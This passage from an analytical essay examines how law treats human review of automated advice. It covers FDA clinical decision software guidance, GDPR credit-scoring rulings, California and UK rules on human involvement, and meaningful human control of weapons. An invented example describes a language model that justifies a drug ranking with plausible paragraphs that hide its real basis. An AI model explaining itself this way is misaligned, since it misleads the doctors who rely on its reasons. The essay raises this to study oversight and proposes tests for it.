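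The list also fits awkwardly with the purpose of the criterion. Congress exempted only software that doctors are not meant to defer to, but good test results are a reason to defer. A doctor who follows a program because it was right in 95% of trial cases may be acting sensibly, but she is relying primarily on its recommendation. Congress intended her to use the information to judge whether the recommendation suits this patient.

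### Two programs that rank drugs

Two of the FDA's examples show the difference that information can make. One program ranks authorised treatments for cancer, and the other ranks them for depression. Both search a database of clinical studies using the patient's diagnosis and demographics, and both identify the patient information they use. Neither is for urgent decisions. Only the cancer program meets the fourth criterion.

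The cancer program identifies the full study reports and briefly summarizes each study's strength. It also shows how it selected the studies and ranked the drugs, identifies the studies that best match the patient, and lists the warnings on the drugs' labels. The depression program doesn't make the full reports available or identify the best-matching studies or the warnings.

Suppose a psychiatrist uses the depression program for a 76-year-old man who takes a heart drug, and the program ranks drug A above drug B. She can't tell whether the studies of A included anyone his age, or whether A is safe with his heart drug, so she can only accept the ranking or ignore it. If the program supplied the kind of information the cancer program does, she could open the best-matching study, see that it excluded people over 65, read the warning about heart drugs and choose B.

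The rule works best here, because study reports and drug labels come from outside the program and can contain evidence against its advice. But reading them takes time, and in the cancer example the FDA assumes that the professional has "sufficient time and training" to assess the studies. A busy clinic would need to check that assumption above all.

### Decisions too urgent to review

Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, whatever information comes with it, because the FDA thinks a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of its advice. An alarm that warns of sepsis or stroke, such as Epic's sepsis alarm, is therefore a device. So is a program that uses a radiologist's report on a suspected stroke to indicate whether to start a particular drug. The emergency doctor's tool would still be regulated if it read the radiologist's report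 instead of the scan.

It is less clear when a decision counts as urgent. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble can avoid regulation, but not if it predicts trouble in the next 24 hours. In the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public meeting on 11 March, an official added that some warnings about the next 24 hours might still avoid regulation, and that use in acute care doesn't settle the question by itself. The law firm Covington points out that the FDA still hasn't said when a decision is time-critical.

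The FDA justifies this rule by citing automation bias, which it expects to increase when people have no time to consider other information. The agency distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the software didn't prompt her. The fourth criterion does much less to prevent errors of omission, because when the software fails to flag a patient who needs treatment, there is no recommendation whose basis the doctor could review.

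### What changed in 2026

The FDA's previous guidance, from September 2022, dealt with urgency and automation bias mainly under the third criterion, as shown in Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), a transcript with the wrong year in its title.

| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Urgent decisions** | Fail the third criterion | Fail the fourth criterion |
| **Automation bias** | A reason to exclude urgent decisions and to prefer lists to single answers | A reason to exclude urgent decisions |
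| **A single specific answer** | Fails the third criterion | Still fails, but the FDA won't enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| **Software for patients** | Not exempt | Not exempt |

The change for programs that give a single answer matters most in practice. Under the 2022 guidance, as Covington describes it, developers seemed to have to list several options even when only one made medical sense. The FDA now exercises what it calls enforcement discretion. For example, a program that recommends one particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics is still legally a device, but the FDA doesn't intend to apply the device rules to it.

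Covington notes that the FDA doesn't explain how a developer should decide that only one option is clinically appropriate. In another FDA example, the software itself may make that judgement, showing a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". The danger is that the software will wrongly rule out an alternative, which the doctor may then not see on the screen. She would have to notice from the stated basis, or from the patient, that something was missing.

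Still, giving up the list may reduce safety only slightly. The FDA assumed in 2022 that people accept a single answer more readily than a list, but Spitzer and colleagues' trial suggested the opposite, although it included few wrong answers. Offering several options may do less for safety than helping people check them.

### Software for patients

The third criterion mentions only health care professionals, so the FDA treats software that gives such recommendations to patients or their caregivers as a device. One of its examples is a program that calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes. The same division of labour applies here, since most patients can't review the basis of medical advice and need somebody else to check the software.

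In practice, patients get less protection than this suggests. Under other policies, the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules for some lower-risk software. Covington found nothing new about health chatbots or symptom checkers in the January guidance. Whether software counts as a device also depends on what its developer intends, so a company selling a general-purpose chatbot could argue that it never meant the chatbot to diagnose anyone. MedTech Dive reported after August 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, although consumer tools were spreading. So the man with the headache would probably have been using a chatbot the FDA had never reviewed.

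In August the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) reports that the FDA's discussion paper would assess risk by how independently a system acts and how much harm an error could do. The agency is considering an approach modelled on medical training and licensing, in which a system would first take standard tests and then show its competence in more realistic clinical conditions. That would give patients evidence of the system's track record. But the discussion paper isn't guidance, and the comment period runs until 19 October.

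### A language model that cites guidelines

None of the FDA's examples involves a language model, so this one is invented. A family doctor sees a 78-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. At a routine appointment, a language model processes the patient's notes and ranks three blood thinners. Its output links to the current guideline, lists the facts it used (her age, weight and last kidney test) and flags that the kidney test is eight months old. It also includes three clear paragraphs on why the top-ranked drug is best for someone with weak kidneys. The developer supplies a plain account of how it trained and tested the model.

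However, the model put that drug first because of an old letter in the notes saying another doctor preferred it. Without the letter, the model would have put the second drug first. The three paragraphs don't mention the letter.

On paper, this software would probably meet the criteria. It analyses medical information but no images, gives a professional a list of options, and comes with everything the FDA recommends. At the March meeting, the FDA official said only that software using a language model "may" meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency could object that the developer hadn't identified the letter as an input, but the developer might reply that it had listed the patient's notes. The FDA also wants recommendations to rest on well-understood and accepted sources. A model trained on huge amounts of text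 may draw on much besides the guideline it cites, so a developer that restricted it to approved guidelines would have a stronger case.

Whether the software serves the purpose of the criterion depends on whether "basis" means what justifies the recommendation or what produced it. The doctor can check the justification by opening the guideline and looking up the kidney test, but she can't review what produced the recommendation, because the software's paragraphs are plausible without accurately describing how it got there. Checking the justification is good enough for deciding whether the drug is acceptable. It is less satisfactory for the ranking, since the guideline may allow all three drugs and the doctor wanted help choosing between them. She thinks the ranking is based on the patient's kidney function, when it actually repeats a colleague's preference.

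She also has only ten minutes. The paragraphs answer her questions and the link looks respectable, so she may well prescribe the first drug without opening the guideline. If she does, she will have relied primarily on the recommendation, even though she had everything she needed to review it.

The developer could test whether this happens by giving doctors cases with wrong rankings and no more time than they have at work. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the doctors followed 30 of 100 wrong rankings when they saw only the list and the guideline, and 50 of 100 when they also saw the paragraphs. The paragraphs would then defeat the purpose of the criterion, even though they gave the doctors more to review.

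### Whether anyone has to check

The FDA doesn't routinely expect such a test. Its guidance mentions only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases". Asked in March what kind of testing would be suitable, the FDA official said the agency had no specific recommendations, though it might request test results if it doubted that a product met the fourth criterion. A developer unsure of its product's status can ask the FDA, but one that concludes its software is exempt can sell it without the agency's agreement. The seller is therefore often the first, and possibly the only, party to judge whether its customers can review the advice.

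The exemption also sets no minimum accuracy, and neither does the guidance, although it recommends that developers describe how well their software did in tests. A doctor could decide not to use software that had done poorly, but only if she read the results and recognised that they were poor.

The rule could encourage companies to add explanations that only make their advice look reviewable. A company with an opaque program has a commercial reason to do this, because the FDA might then not regulate the program. The FDA asks for the real basis of the advice, but its guidance recommends no test of whether an explanation is faithful. Still, several items on the FDA's list would help even if nobody tested them. For example, a warning that the kidney test is out of date gives the doctor a specific reason to hesitate, unlike a fluent paragraph in favour of the drug.

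### Too strict or too lenient?

Lawyers who advise the industry have complained about the rule on urgent decisions. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, the FDA cites only a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute to support its concern about automation bias, and that article predates widespread smartphone use. Cooley adds that physicians make critical, time-sensitive decisions throughout their practice.

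The complaint about the evidence is fair, but the FDA could have cited better evidence, such as the recent trials in which doctors received wrong advice from AI. Those trials give less support to the claim that urgency makes the problem worse, since they didn't compare hurried doctors with unhurried ones. The claim is plausible, but it should be tested directly because the FDA uses it to exclude a whole class of software from the exemption.

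BioWorld's *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software* reports that the lawyer Brad Thompson also objected on legal grounds, because the 2022 guidance added urgency to a test that Congress had written without it. Moving urgency to the fourth criterion gives the FDA a better answer, because nobody can independently review something without time to read it. But the statute, as published on govinfo, also lets the government regulate exempt software again if serious harm is reasonably likely, after publishing its evidence and inviting comments for at least 30 days. One factor the government must consider is whether professionals have a "reasonable opportunity" to review the basis of the software's advice. A critic could therefore argue that Congress wanted the FDA to use that procedure for urgent software case by case, rather than exclude all of it from the exemption in advance.

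The opposite worry is that the FDA will now review too little. When the agency issued the new guidance, its commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, said it would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Mondaq's *A Busy Day In The (CDRH) Neighborhood* describes the guidance as a more expansive reading of the exemption, and says it was unusual for the FDA to make such changes without asking for public comment. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) concludes that professionals can now use software in more ways without it counting as a device, because the FDA has dropped automation and urgency from the third criterion. Both articles present the changes mainly as good news for developers, but patients might see them differently.

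The second article overstates the change, because the FDA moved both factors to the fourth criterion. Similarly, Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026) says the agency has softened its demands for transparency, but FDA officials said in March that those recommendations hadn't fundamentally changed. Covington doesn't see a fundamental deregulatory shift either.

FDA oversight has loosened most clearly for software that gives a single answer. The agency still has authority over the antibiotic program but no longer intends to use it. If the program recommends the wrong drug, federal device law in practice leaves it to the doctor to notice.

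## Credit scores and the line between a human and an automated decision

Under the American rule, some software escapes regulation partly because a professional can check its advice. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, makes a similar distinction to protect the people affected, giving them extra rights when a computer alone makes an important decision about them. A lender therefore has a reason to claim that a human made the decision, even if that person only followed a credit score.

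Article 22 of the GDPR gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. A company can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with her, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, she can have a human step in, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

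### When a score is already a decision

*OQ v Land Hessen*, a 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, is usually known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA estimates how likely someone is to repay a loan by comparing them with people who share their characteristics, and it supplies the resulting score to lenders.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them, saying these were trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

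If that argument had succeeded, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation of her score. SCHUFA would have owed her none because it hadn't decided anything, and the lender couldn't have explained the score because lenders generally don't have the necessary information. The CJEU called this a "lacuna in legal protection".

The judges closed the gap by reading "decision" broadly enough to include the score itself. Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. A score's effects depended on what lenders did with it, and the German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. On 7 December 2023, the CJEU concluded that producing a score is itself an automated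 decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

Such scoring is unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether a German law on scoring provided a valid exception. It also didn't settle whether the lender's own refusal counts as an automated decision.

So signing the letter doesn't make a decision human if the person signing merely followed a score. The test is how much the score matters in practice, and the judgment sets no standard for what the lender's staff must understand. Suppose a bank employee handles 200 applications with low scores and refuses 196 of them. The refusal rate is 98% whether she opened none of the files or read them all carefully and found that the score was nearly always right. Strictly, a careful employee who would have refused the same 196 people without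 seeing the score isn't drawing strongly on it. But the refusal rate can't show this, and the judges didn't explain how a bank could prove it.

The ruling doesn't treat strong reliance on a score as a mistake. If the score predicts well, following it nearly every time may be the lender's best option. Strong reliance matters because it gives the refused applicant rights against the agency, the only party able to explain the score. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the argument rests on a factual finding about how banks use SCHUFA's scores. A score that lenders treated as one consideration among many might therefore fall outside Article 22.

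### A refused phone contract

The applicant needs to understand the score to decide whether to challenge it, while a lender needs to know whether to rely on it. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, deals with what a company has to tell the applicant.

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", but the information it sent her, including a score, showed that her credit was very good. The explanation therefore seems to have described a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal.

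An Austrian court held in 2019 that the company had broken the GDPR. The city authority responsible for enforcing that judgment then decided that the company had done enough, although it had told CK nothing more, and she went to court again. An expert appointed by the second court listed what she needed as a minimum:

1. the personal data about her that the company had used;
2. the mathematical formula behind the score;
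3. the value she had received for each factor;
4. the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check the answer, which would require the company to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". However complicated its system is, the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form". A complex formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

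People have to understand why a decision went against them before they can effectively contest it. CK could have studied a page of algebra and still not known whether the problem was her age, her address or a mistake in the records. The judgment requires that she can understand which of her data the company used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", which is closer to what she needed, but press releases aren't binding.

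The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful, not just plausible. If Dun & Bradstreet gave the operator an unfavourable assessment and CK a favourable one, it has to explain how it arrived at the unfavourable one. The Austrian court also asked whether CK must get enough information to check that the explanation is true, but the CJEU did not include that requirement in its answer. She has a separate right to check that her personal data are correct, but this doesn't show her how the company combined them.

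An authority or a court may see more than the applicant does. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it has to give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law generally barred access that would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that EU law doesn't allow such a rule because the interests must be weighed case by case.

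This arrangement is sensible because an official with the formula and a list of scores is more likely to find out whether an explanation is faithful than a phone customer with the same papers. It is also slow. In this dispute over a contract worth €10 a month, more than five years passed between the first Austrian judgment and the CJEU's ruling.

### A counterfactual with numbers

The CJEU suggested that the Austrian court could find an explanation clear enough if it told CK how far a change in her data "would have led to a different result". This kind of explanation is called counterfactual.

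In an invented case, Lena applies for a phone contract, and the operator accepts anyone with at least 50 points. A credit company calculates her score like this:

| Factor | Rule | Lena | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | Same for everyone | | 50 |
| Time at current address | +4 per year | 1 year | +4 |
| Monthly income | +1 for every €100 above €1,000 | €2,000 | +10 |
| Unpaid bills on record | −15 each | 1 | −15 |
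| Neighbourhood | −8 if many residents have defaulted | Yes | −8 |
| **Total** | | | **41** |

Lena is nine points short. The company doesn't send her the table, but tells her that any one of three changes would have got her the contract: no unpaid bill on record (56 points), an income of €2,900 a month (50 points), or four years at her address (53 points).

She can use this information in several ways. If the unpaid bill belongs to a previous tenant with the same surname, she now knows that she lost the contract because of this one entry and that it is worth correcting. If the bill is hers, she can contest the decision by showing that she withheld the money because the washing machine arrived broken. If she has no good answer, she may decide not to contest it.

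She can also easily test whether the explanation is faithful. If the company deletes the bill and her score stays at 41, either the explanation was wrong or the company has since changed its rules.

However, the explanation doesn't mention her neighbourhood, which lowered her score by 8 points. Without that deduction she would still have had only 49, so the result would have been the same. With one more year at her address as well, she would have had 53. If she had known about the deduction, she might have objected that the company was marking her down for what her neighbours did. The company also chooses which changes to mention, so it could tell her only about her income, which she can't dispute or easily raise.

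Lena also cannot tell whether the score is accurate. The company would send her the same three sentences whether 3 in 100 people with 41 points fail to pay their phone bills or 40 in 100 do. Nor can she tell from those sentences whether the rule is fair. The points for time at an address might count mostly against refugees and young people, but someone would have to examine the results of thousands of applicants to find out.

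European law puts those duties on companies and regulators instead of applicants. The preamble to the GDPR says companies should use appropriate statistical procedures, keep the risk of errors low and prevent discriminatory effects. The German law in the SCHUFA case allowed scoring only with data "demonstrably relevant" to the prediction and prohibited scores based on addresses alone. Data protection authorities can demand whatever information they need to investigate.

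Applicants might not understand even three short sentences, because counterfactuals did so poorly in the experiment with loan applications. But that experiment didn't test whether people could contest a refusal, so it doesn't show whether Lena could use what the company told her. The CJEU requires an intelligible explanation, but doesn't require anyone to check that the applicant has understood it.

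### When a human's part in the decision is real

The SCHUFA ruling gives applicants rights against the agency that produces a score, but doesn't settle what a lender's employee must do for the decision to be her own. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act separately sets requirements for people who oversee high-risk systems. California and the UK have both legislated on when human involvement counts.

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA)'s *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses must follow the part on automated decisions from 1 January 2027, according to the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). They will then have to notify people before using automated decision technology, let them opt out and give them access to information about it. The CPPA says these duties apply only to significant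 decisions made without human involvement.

Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* quotes the agency's definition of human involvement. The reviewer has to do three things:

1. "Know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision".
2. Review and analyse the output and "any other information that is relevant".
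3. Have "the authority to make or change the decision" on the basis of that analysis.

Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* confirms that the final regulations kept all three. The first makes understanding part of the legal test but leaves unclear how much a reviewer has to understand. In one sense, an employee of the phone operator knows how to use Lena's score if she knows that 41 is less than 50. To judge whether Lena deserves an exception, the employee would also have to know how often people with 41 points pay and in what kinds of cases the score is wrong. The CPPA responded to comments on the definition by saying that no further clarification was needed at that time.

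An earlier draft of California's rules was closer to SCHUFA. According to SHRM's *What Is ADMT*, it also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, such as a score that a reviewer used as a primary factor. The final definition is narrower. Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom had urged the agency not to stifle the industry. The agency also deleted language about evaluating the need for human involvement from the rules on risk assessments, according to the CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*.

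California uses much the same standard for someone who reviews an appeal. The National Law Review explains that the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, consider the information the consumer sends in, and have the authority to change the decision. That would suit Lena, whose best argument is a fact about a bill that the computer didn't have.

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the country's version of the GDPR, with full effect from 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. The tighter restrictions now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.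 For other significant automated decisions, organisations must inform people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

The Act doesn't define "meaningful", although ministers may specify by regulation what counts. It requires anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful to consider "the extent to which the decision is reached by means of profiling". Credit scoring is a form of profiling, so a lender that decides most cases by credit score will probably find it harder to show that its staff are meaningfully involved.

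The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decision-making isn't "entirely automated" if it includes an opportunity for a human to "accept, reject or influence the decision", so a process with an override button would pass even if the official never used it.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), its draft guidance on the new law, on 31 March 2026. The guidance is meant to help organisations work out, among other things, whether their decisions are solely automated. The consultation closed on 29 May, and a final version is to follow. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report produced with the law firm Shoosmiths, says that human review must be "more than a token gesture" and should be timely and competent.

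To show how the tests differ, the table applies each one to three hypothetical bank employees who each refuse 196 of 200 applicants with low scores. It assumes that each law covers the bank and that the score always carries great weight.

| The employee | SCHUFA: is the score itself a decision? | California: is there human involvement? | UK: is the involvement meaningful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs the refusals but can't change them | Yes | No | No |
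| Can change them but never opens a file | Yes | No | Very probably not |
| Knows how to interpret the score, reads each file and can change the result | Yes | Yes | Probably, but the weight of the score counts against it |

The third employee is the hard case. In California, her work would free the bank from the duties on automated decisions, and applicants would lose the corresponding rights. Under SCHUFA, they could still demand an explanation from the credit agency. The European result seems better for applicants, because a bad score can mislead a conscientious employee, and an applicant who knows her own circumstances may notice what the employee missed. But California's test gives a bank more reason to train its staff and give them real authority, since under SCHUFA the score may still count as an automated decision however well the staff review it.

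Organisations are also poor judges of how much humans are involved in their decisions. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about recruitment software between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes its finding that many were "likely relying on solely automated decisions" as part of the process. Many of them had described their tools as decision support, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. The employers may have believed this, since a recruiter who sees only the candidates the software has passed can feel that she is making all the decisions.

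A bank could test its staff more directly by adding ten made-up files with wrongly low scores to each employee's queue. An employee who reads the files might approve eight of them, while one who never opens them would approve none, even though both had refused 196 of the 200 real applicants.

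## Meaningful human control in weapons and in medicine

A soldier who presses a button to attack a target marked by a computer may know nothing about the target except that the computer chose it. His role resembles that of a bank employee who signs refusals she can't change. Campaigners who thought this kind of human involvement inadequate began to ask for "meaningful human control", and philosophers later developed the idea into a theory that also applies to hospitals.

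### Why pressing a button isn't enough

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British group that campaigns for legal controls on weapons. In March 2013 the UK government promised that its weapons would always be under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence paper had called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and argued that this could be legal. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) replied that a human sets some limits on the mission of even a fully autonomous weapon, so a promise of "human control" rules out very little.

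The group wanted meaningful control over each individual attack, with at least three requirements:

1. **Information.** The operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the reason for suggesting this target, the aims of the mission, and the immediate and longer-term effects of the weapon there.
2. **Action.** A human has to do something to start the attack.
3. **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the result.

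The soldier at the console meets only the requirement that a person act. Article 36 (2015) wrote in a briefing for British MPs that control has to involve more than someone pressing a button when a computer prompts them to.

Some older weapons attack automatically, such as ship guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Article 36 notes that people defend these as lawful because the operator understands what sets off the sensor and controls where and for how long it is switched on. The operator doesn't approve each shot but has a good idea of what the gun will fire at.

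A good track record in testing is not enough to justify relying on a weapon, partly because the laws of war forbid attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. No formula determines when harm is excessive, and lawyers and governments disagree about how to weigh it against military advantage. Testers can count how often a medical tool misses a bleed, but they can't score a weapon's compliance with this rule in the same way, because there is no agreed list of right answers about, for example, how many civilian deaths would be excessive in an attack on a bridge.

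### Tracking: responding to the right reasons

By 2018 many governments and scholars supported meaningful human control, but engineers still didn't know what to build. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out two necessary conditions for it, which they called tracking and tracing.

They started from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. For example, an agoraphobic man may see from his window that someone in the street needs help and agree that he should go, but be unable to leave the house. His phobia keeps him from acting on a reason he accepts, which is a ground for excusing him.

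Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same test to a whole system, including the software, the people who use it and the rules they follow. The system has to respond to the facts and to the relevant human reasons. They borrow the test for facts from the philosopher Robert Nozick. For example, the system would report children at the target if there were any, and wouldn't if there were none. The system's behaviour also has to change when the reasons do, so if the commander's reason for attacking no longer holds because children have arrived, the attack has to stop.

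A good score isn't enough to pass the test, because the test concerns what would happen if things were different. The paper's example is a program that distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs. It did very well, but only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon that recognised enemy tanks by the weather in the training pictures would have the same fault.

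The condition doesn't exclude systems that are opaque or sometimes wrong. People have to choose a reasonable threshold for how reliably a system must respond, and the threshold can depend on the setting. They can also make the setting easier. For example, a self-driving car that handles cyclists badly might still be under control on a road with no cyclists.

The relevant reasons can come from people other than the user. A self-driving car should follow the traffic laws a legislature made, whatever its owner thinks of them. The reasons can also be bad ones. If a commander knows that a weapon can't tell civilians from soldiers and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, the paper counts the weapon as under her control. This conclusion sounds odd at first, but it is better than the opposite, which would let her blame the machine for a crime she chose to commit.

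### Tracing: somebody who understands and can answer for it

Tracing concerns the people behind the system. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he hits someone, but he is still responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. Similarly, perhaps nobody can control a weapon at the moment it fires, but somebody may have made a responsible or irresponsible decision to use it.

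For the tracing condition to hold, at least one person who helped to design, program, operate or deploy the system must meet both of these requirements:

- She understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have.
- She understands, or is in a position to understand, that other people may rightly hold her responsible for those effects.

This person can be a designer or a commander who never touches the controls. Like a doctor who relies on a tested tool, she doesn't need to know how the weapon works inside, but she has to know what it is likely to mistake for a target and what would happen then. That isn't easy with an autonomous weapon because, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, the person who activates one may not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where. She therefore has to understand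 everything it might do in the area and time she has allowed it.

The same person has to meet both requirements, understanding the system and accepting responsibility for its use. In one of the paper's examples, the programmers know how limited a weapon is but don't feel responsible for its use, because they expect commanders to use it wisely. The commanders accept that the decision is theirs, but they have had too little training and overestimate the weapon. Everyone has behaved fairly reasonably, but the condition isn't met because no single person both understands the weapon and feels responsible for its use.

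Critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, hold that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda thinks it is enough for commanders to follow proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's, before they deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept Roorda's point that people can exercise control in advance and from far away, but they doubt that a procedure guarantees understanding. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon. It includes the weapon's accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether her staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could take it over, and how well trained its operators are.

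A general with a dozen such systems can't master them all in the middle of a war, and an army that waits until she has may lose to one that doesn't, so one could object that this demands too much. The best reply is that simpler tasks require less understanding. She needs to know much less about a gun that fires only at fast objects over open sea than about a drone that looks for fighters in a city. If nobody can understand what the drone will do in the city, that seems a good reason not to send it there.

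The wording may even be too weak, since a commander who has the weapon's manual but hasn't read it is arguably "in a position to understand" the weapon. An army that took the condition seriously would test her, for example by describing ten situations and asking in which of them the weapon would probably attack the wrong target.

### A system that recommends targets

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israel's military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Unnamed intelligence officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each recommended target before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man. The military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

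On either account, Lavender only recommended targets and people approved the attacks, so it wasn't an autonomous weapon. But Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, told a British parliamentary committee that human control may fall to a morally unacceptable level even when AI performs only some of a weapon system's functions.

At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 180 targets in an hour. He would hardly have time to read why the system had suggested a man, let alone consider who else was in the building. But the time isn't decisive by itself, because a sailor may have even less time to respond to an incoming missile. Tracking depends on whether the officer would have stopped the attack if the man had been a civilian. If the system suggested a baker because his second-hand phone used to belong to a fighter, an officer who checked only that the target was a man would still approve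 the attack.

Whether tracking and tracing fail depends on details that neither the press reports nor the denial settles. The table gives four possible versions.

| Version of the facts | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Officers review each target for 20 seconds, and commanders wrongly think this catches most mistakes | Fails: the attack would go ahead on a civilian whom the commanders want to spare | Fails, unless somebody else understands the risk and accepts responsibility |
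| The review is the same, but commanders know how many mistakes it misses and accept them | Holds for the commanders' reasons, though the attacks may be unlawful | Holds: the commanders can answer for the attacks |
| Analysts check each target against separate intelligence and can reject it, and their commander knows where the database is weak | Holds, if the checks really do catch most mistakes | Holds, if the commander also accepts responsibility |
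| Analysts make the same checks, but only the programmers know where the database is weak, and they think its use is none of their business | May hold | Fails |

The second version is the most uncomfortable because the theory counts it as meaningful human control, although a civilian would be no safer than in the first. Control makes it possible to hold the commanders to account, but their decision can still be wrong.

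Even if the military's denial is true, it isn't enough to establish meaningful human control either. An analyst who "independently" examines a target using another database built on the same phone records will probably repeat the AI's mistake. An army could test its analysts by adding the files of known civilians to their queue.

### What the United Nations talks have agreed

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. In that time, the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control" has become vaguer. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* points out that the campaign group Article 36 asked for control over individual attacks, but that others dropped those words. They might mean control over the weapon system, its critical functions, or each attack.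 A soldier who can switch off a drone controls the weapon in some sense, but he may have no control over whom it attacks before he switches it off.

This is a fair objection to the phrase as a legal rule, because two governments could both promise meaningful human control and do different things. The 2018 account narrows the meaning but doesn't fix it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit that people can still disagree about which reasons are relevant. In their defence, no definition could settle what an army owes to civilians, and theirs at least makes clear that this is what people have to argue about.

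In early September 2026 the treaty's group of experts agreed by consensus on a non-binding set of elements for a possible agreement. The group's earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The adopted report apparently uses "control and human judgment". Neither phrase includes the word "meaningful". UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event at the September session with 'the Retreat from "Meaningful"' in its title.

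Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that the report affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, but that Russia, the United States and others insisted on weakening the text, which lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Some requirement of understanding survived, according to the group's chair. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, he describes measures to reduce risk that depend on people being able to understand the use and expected effects of these weapons. This is close to the first half of the tracing condition and doesn't require anyone to explain how the weapon works inside.

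Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, had asked for something similar in March in its *Statement on Box V* (2026). It called users' "functional understanding" of a system a key component of meaningful human control.

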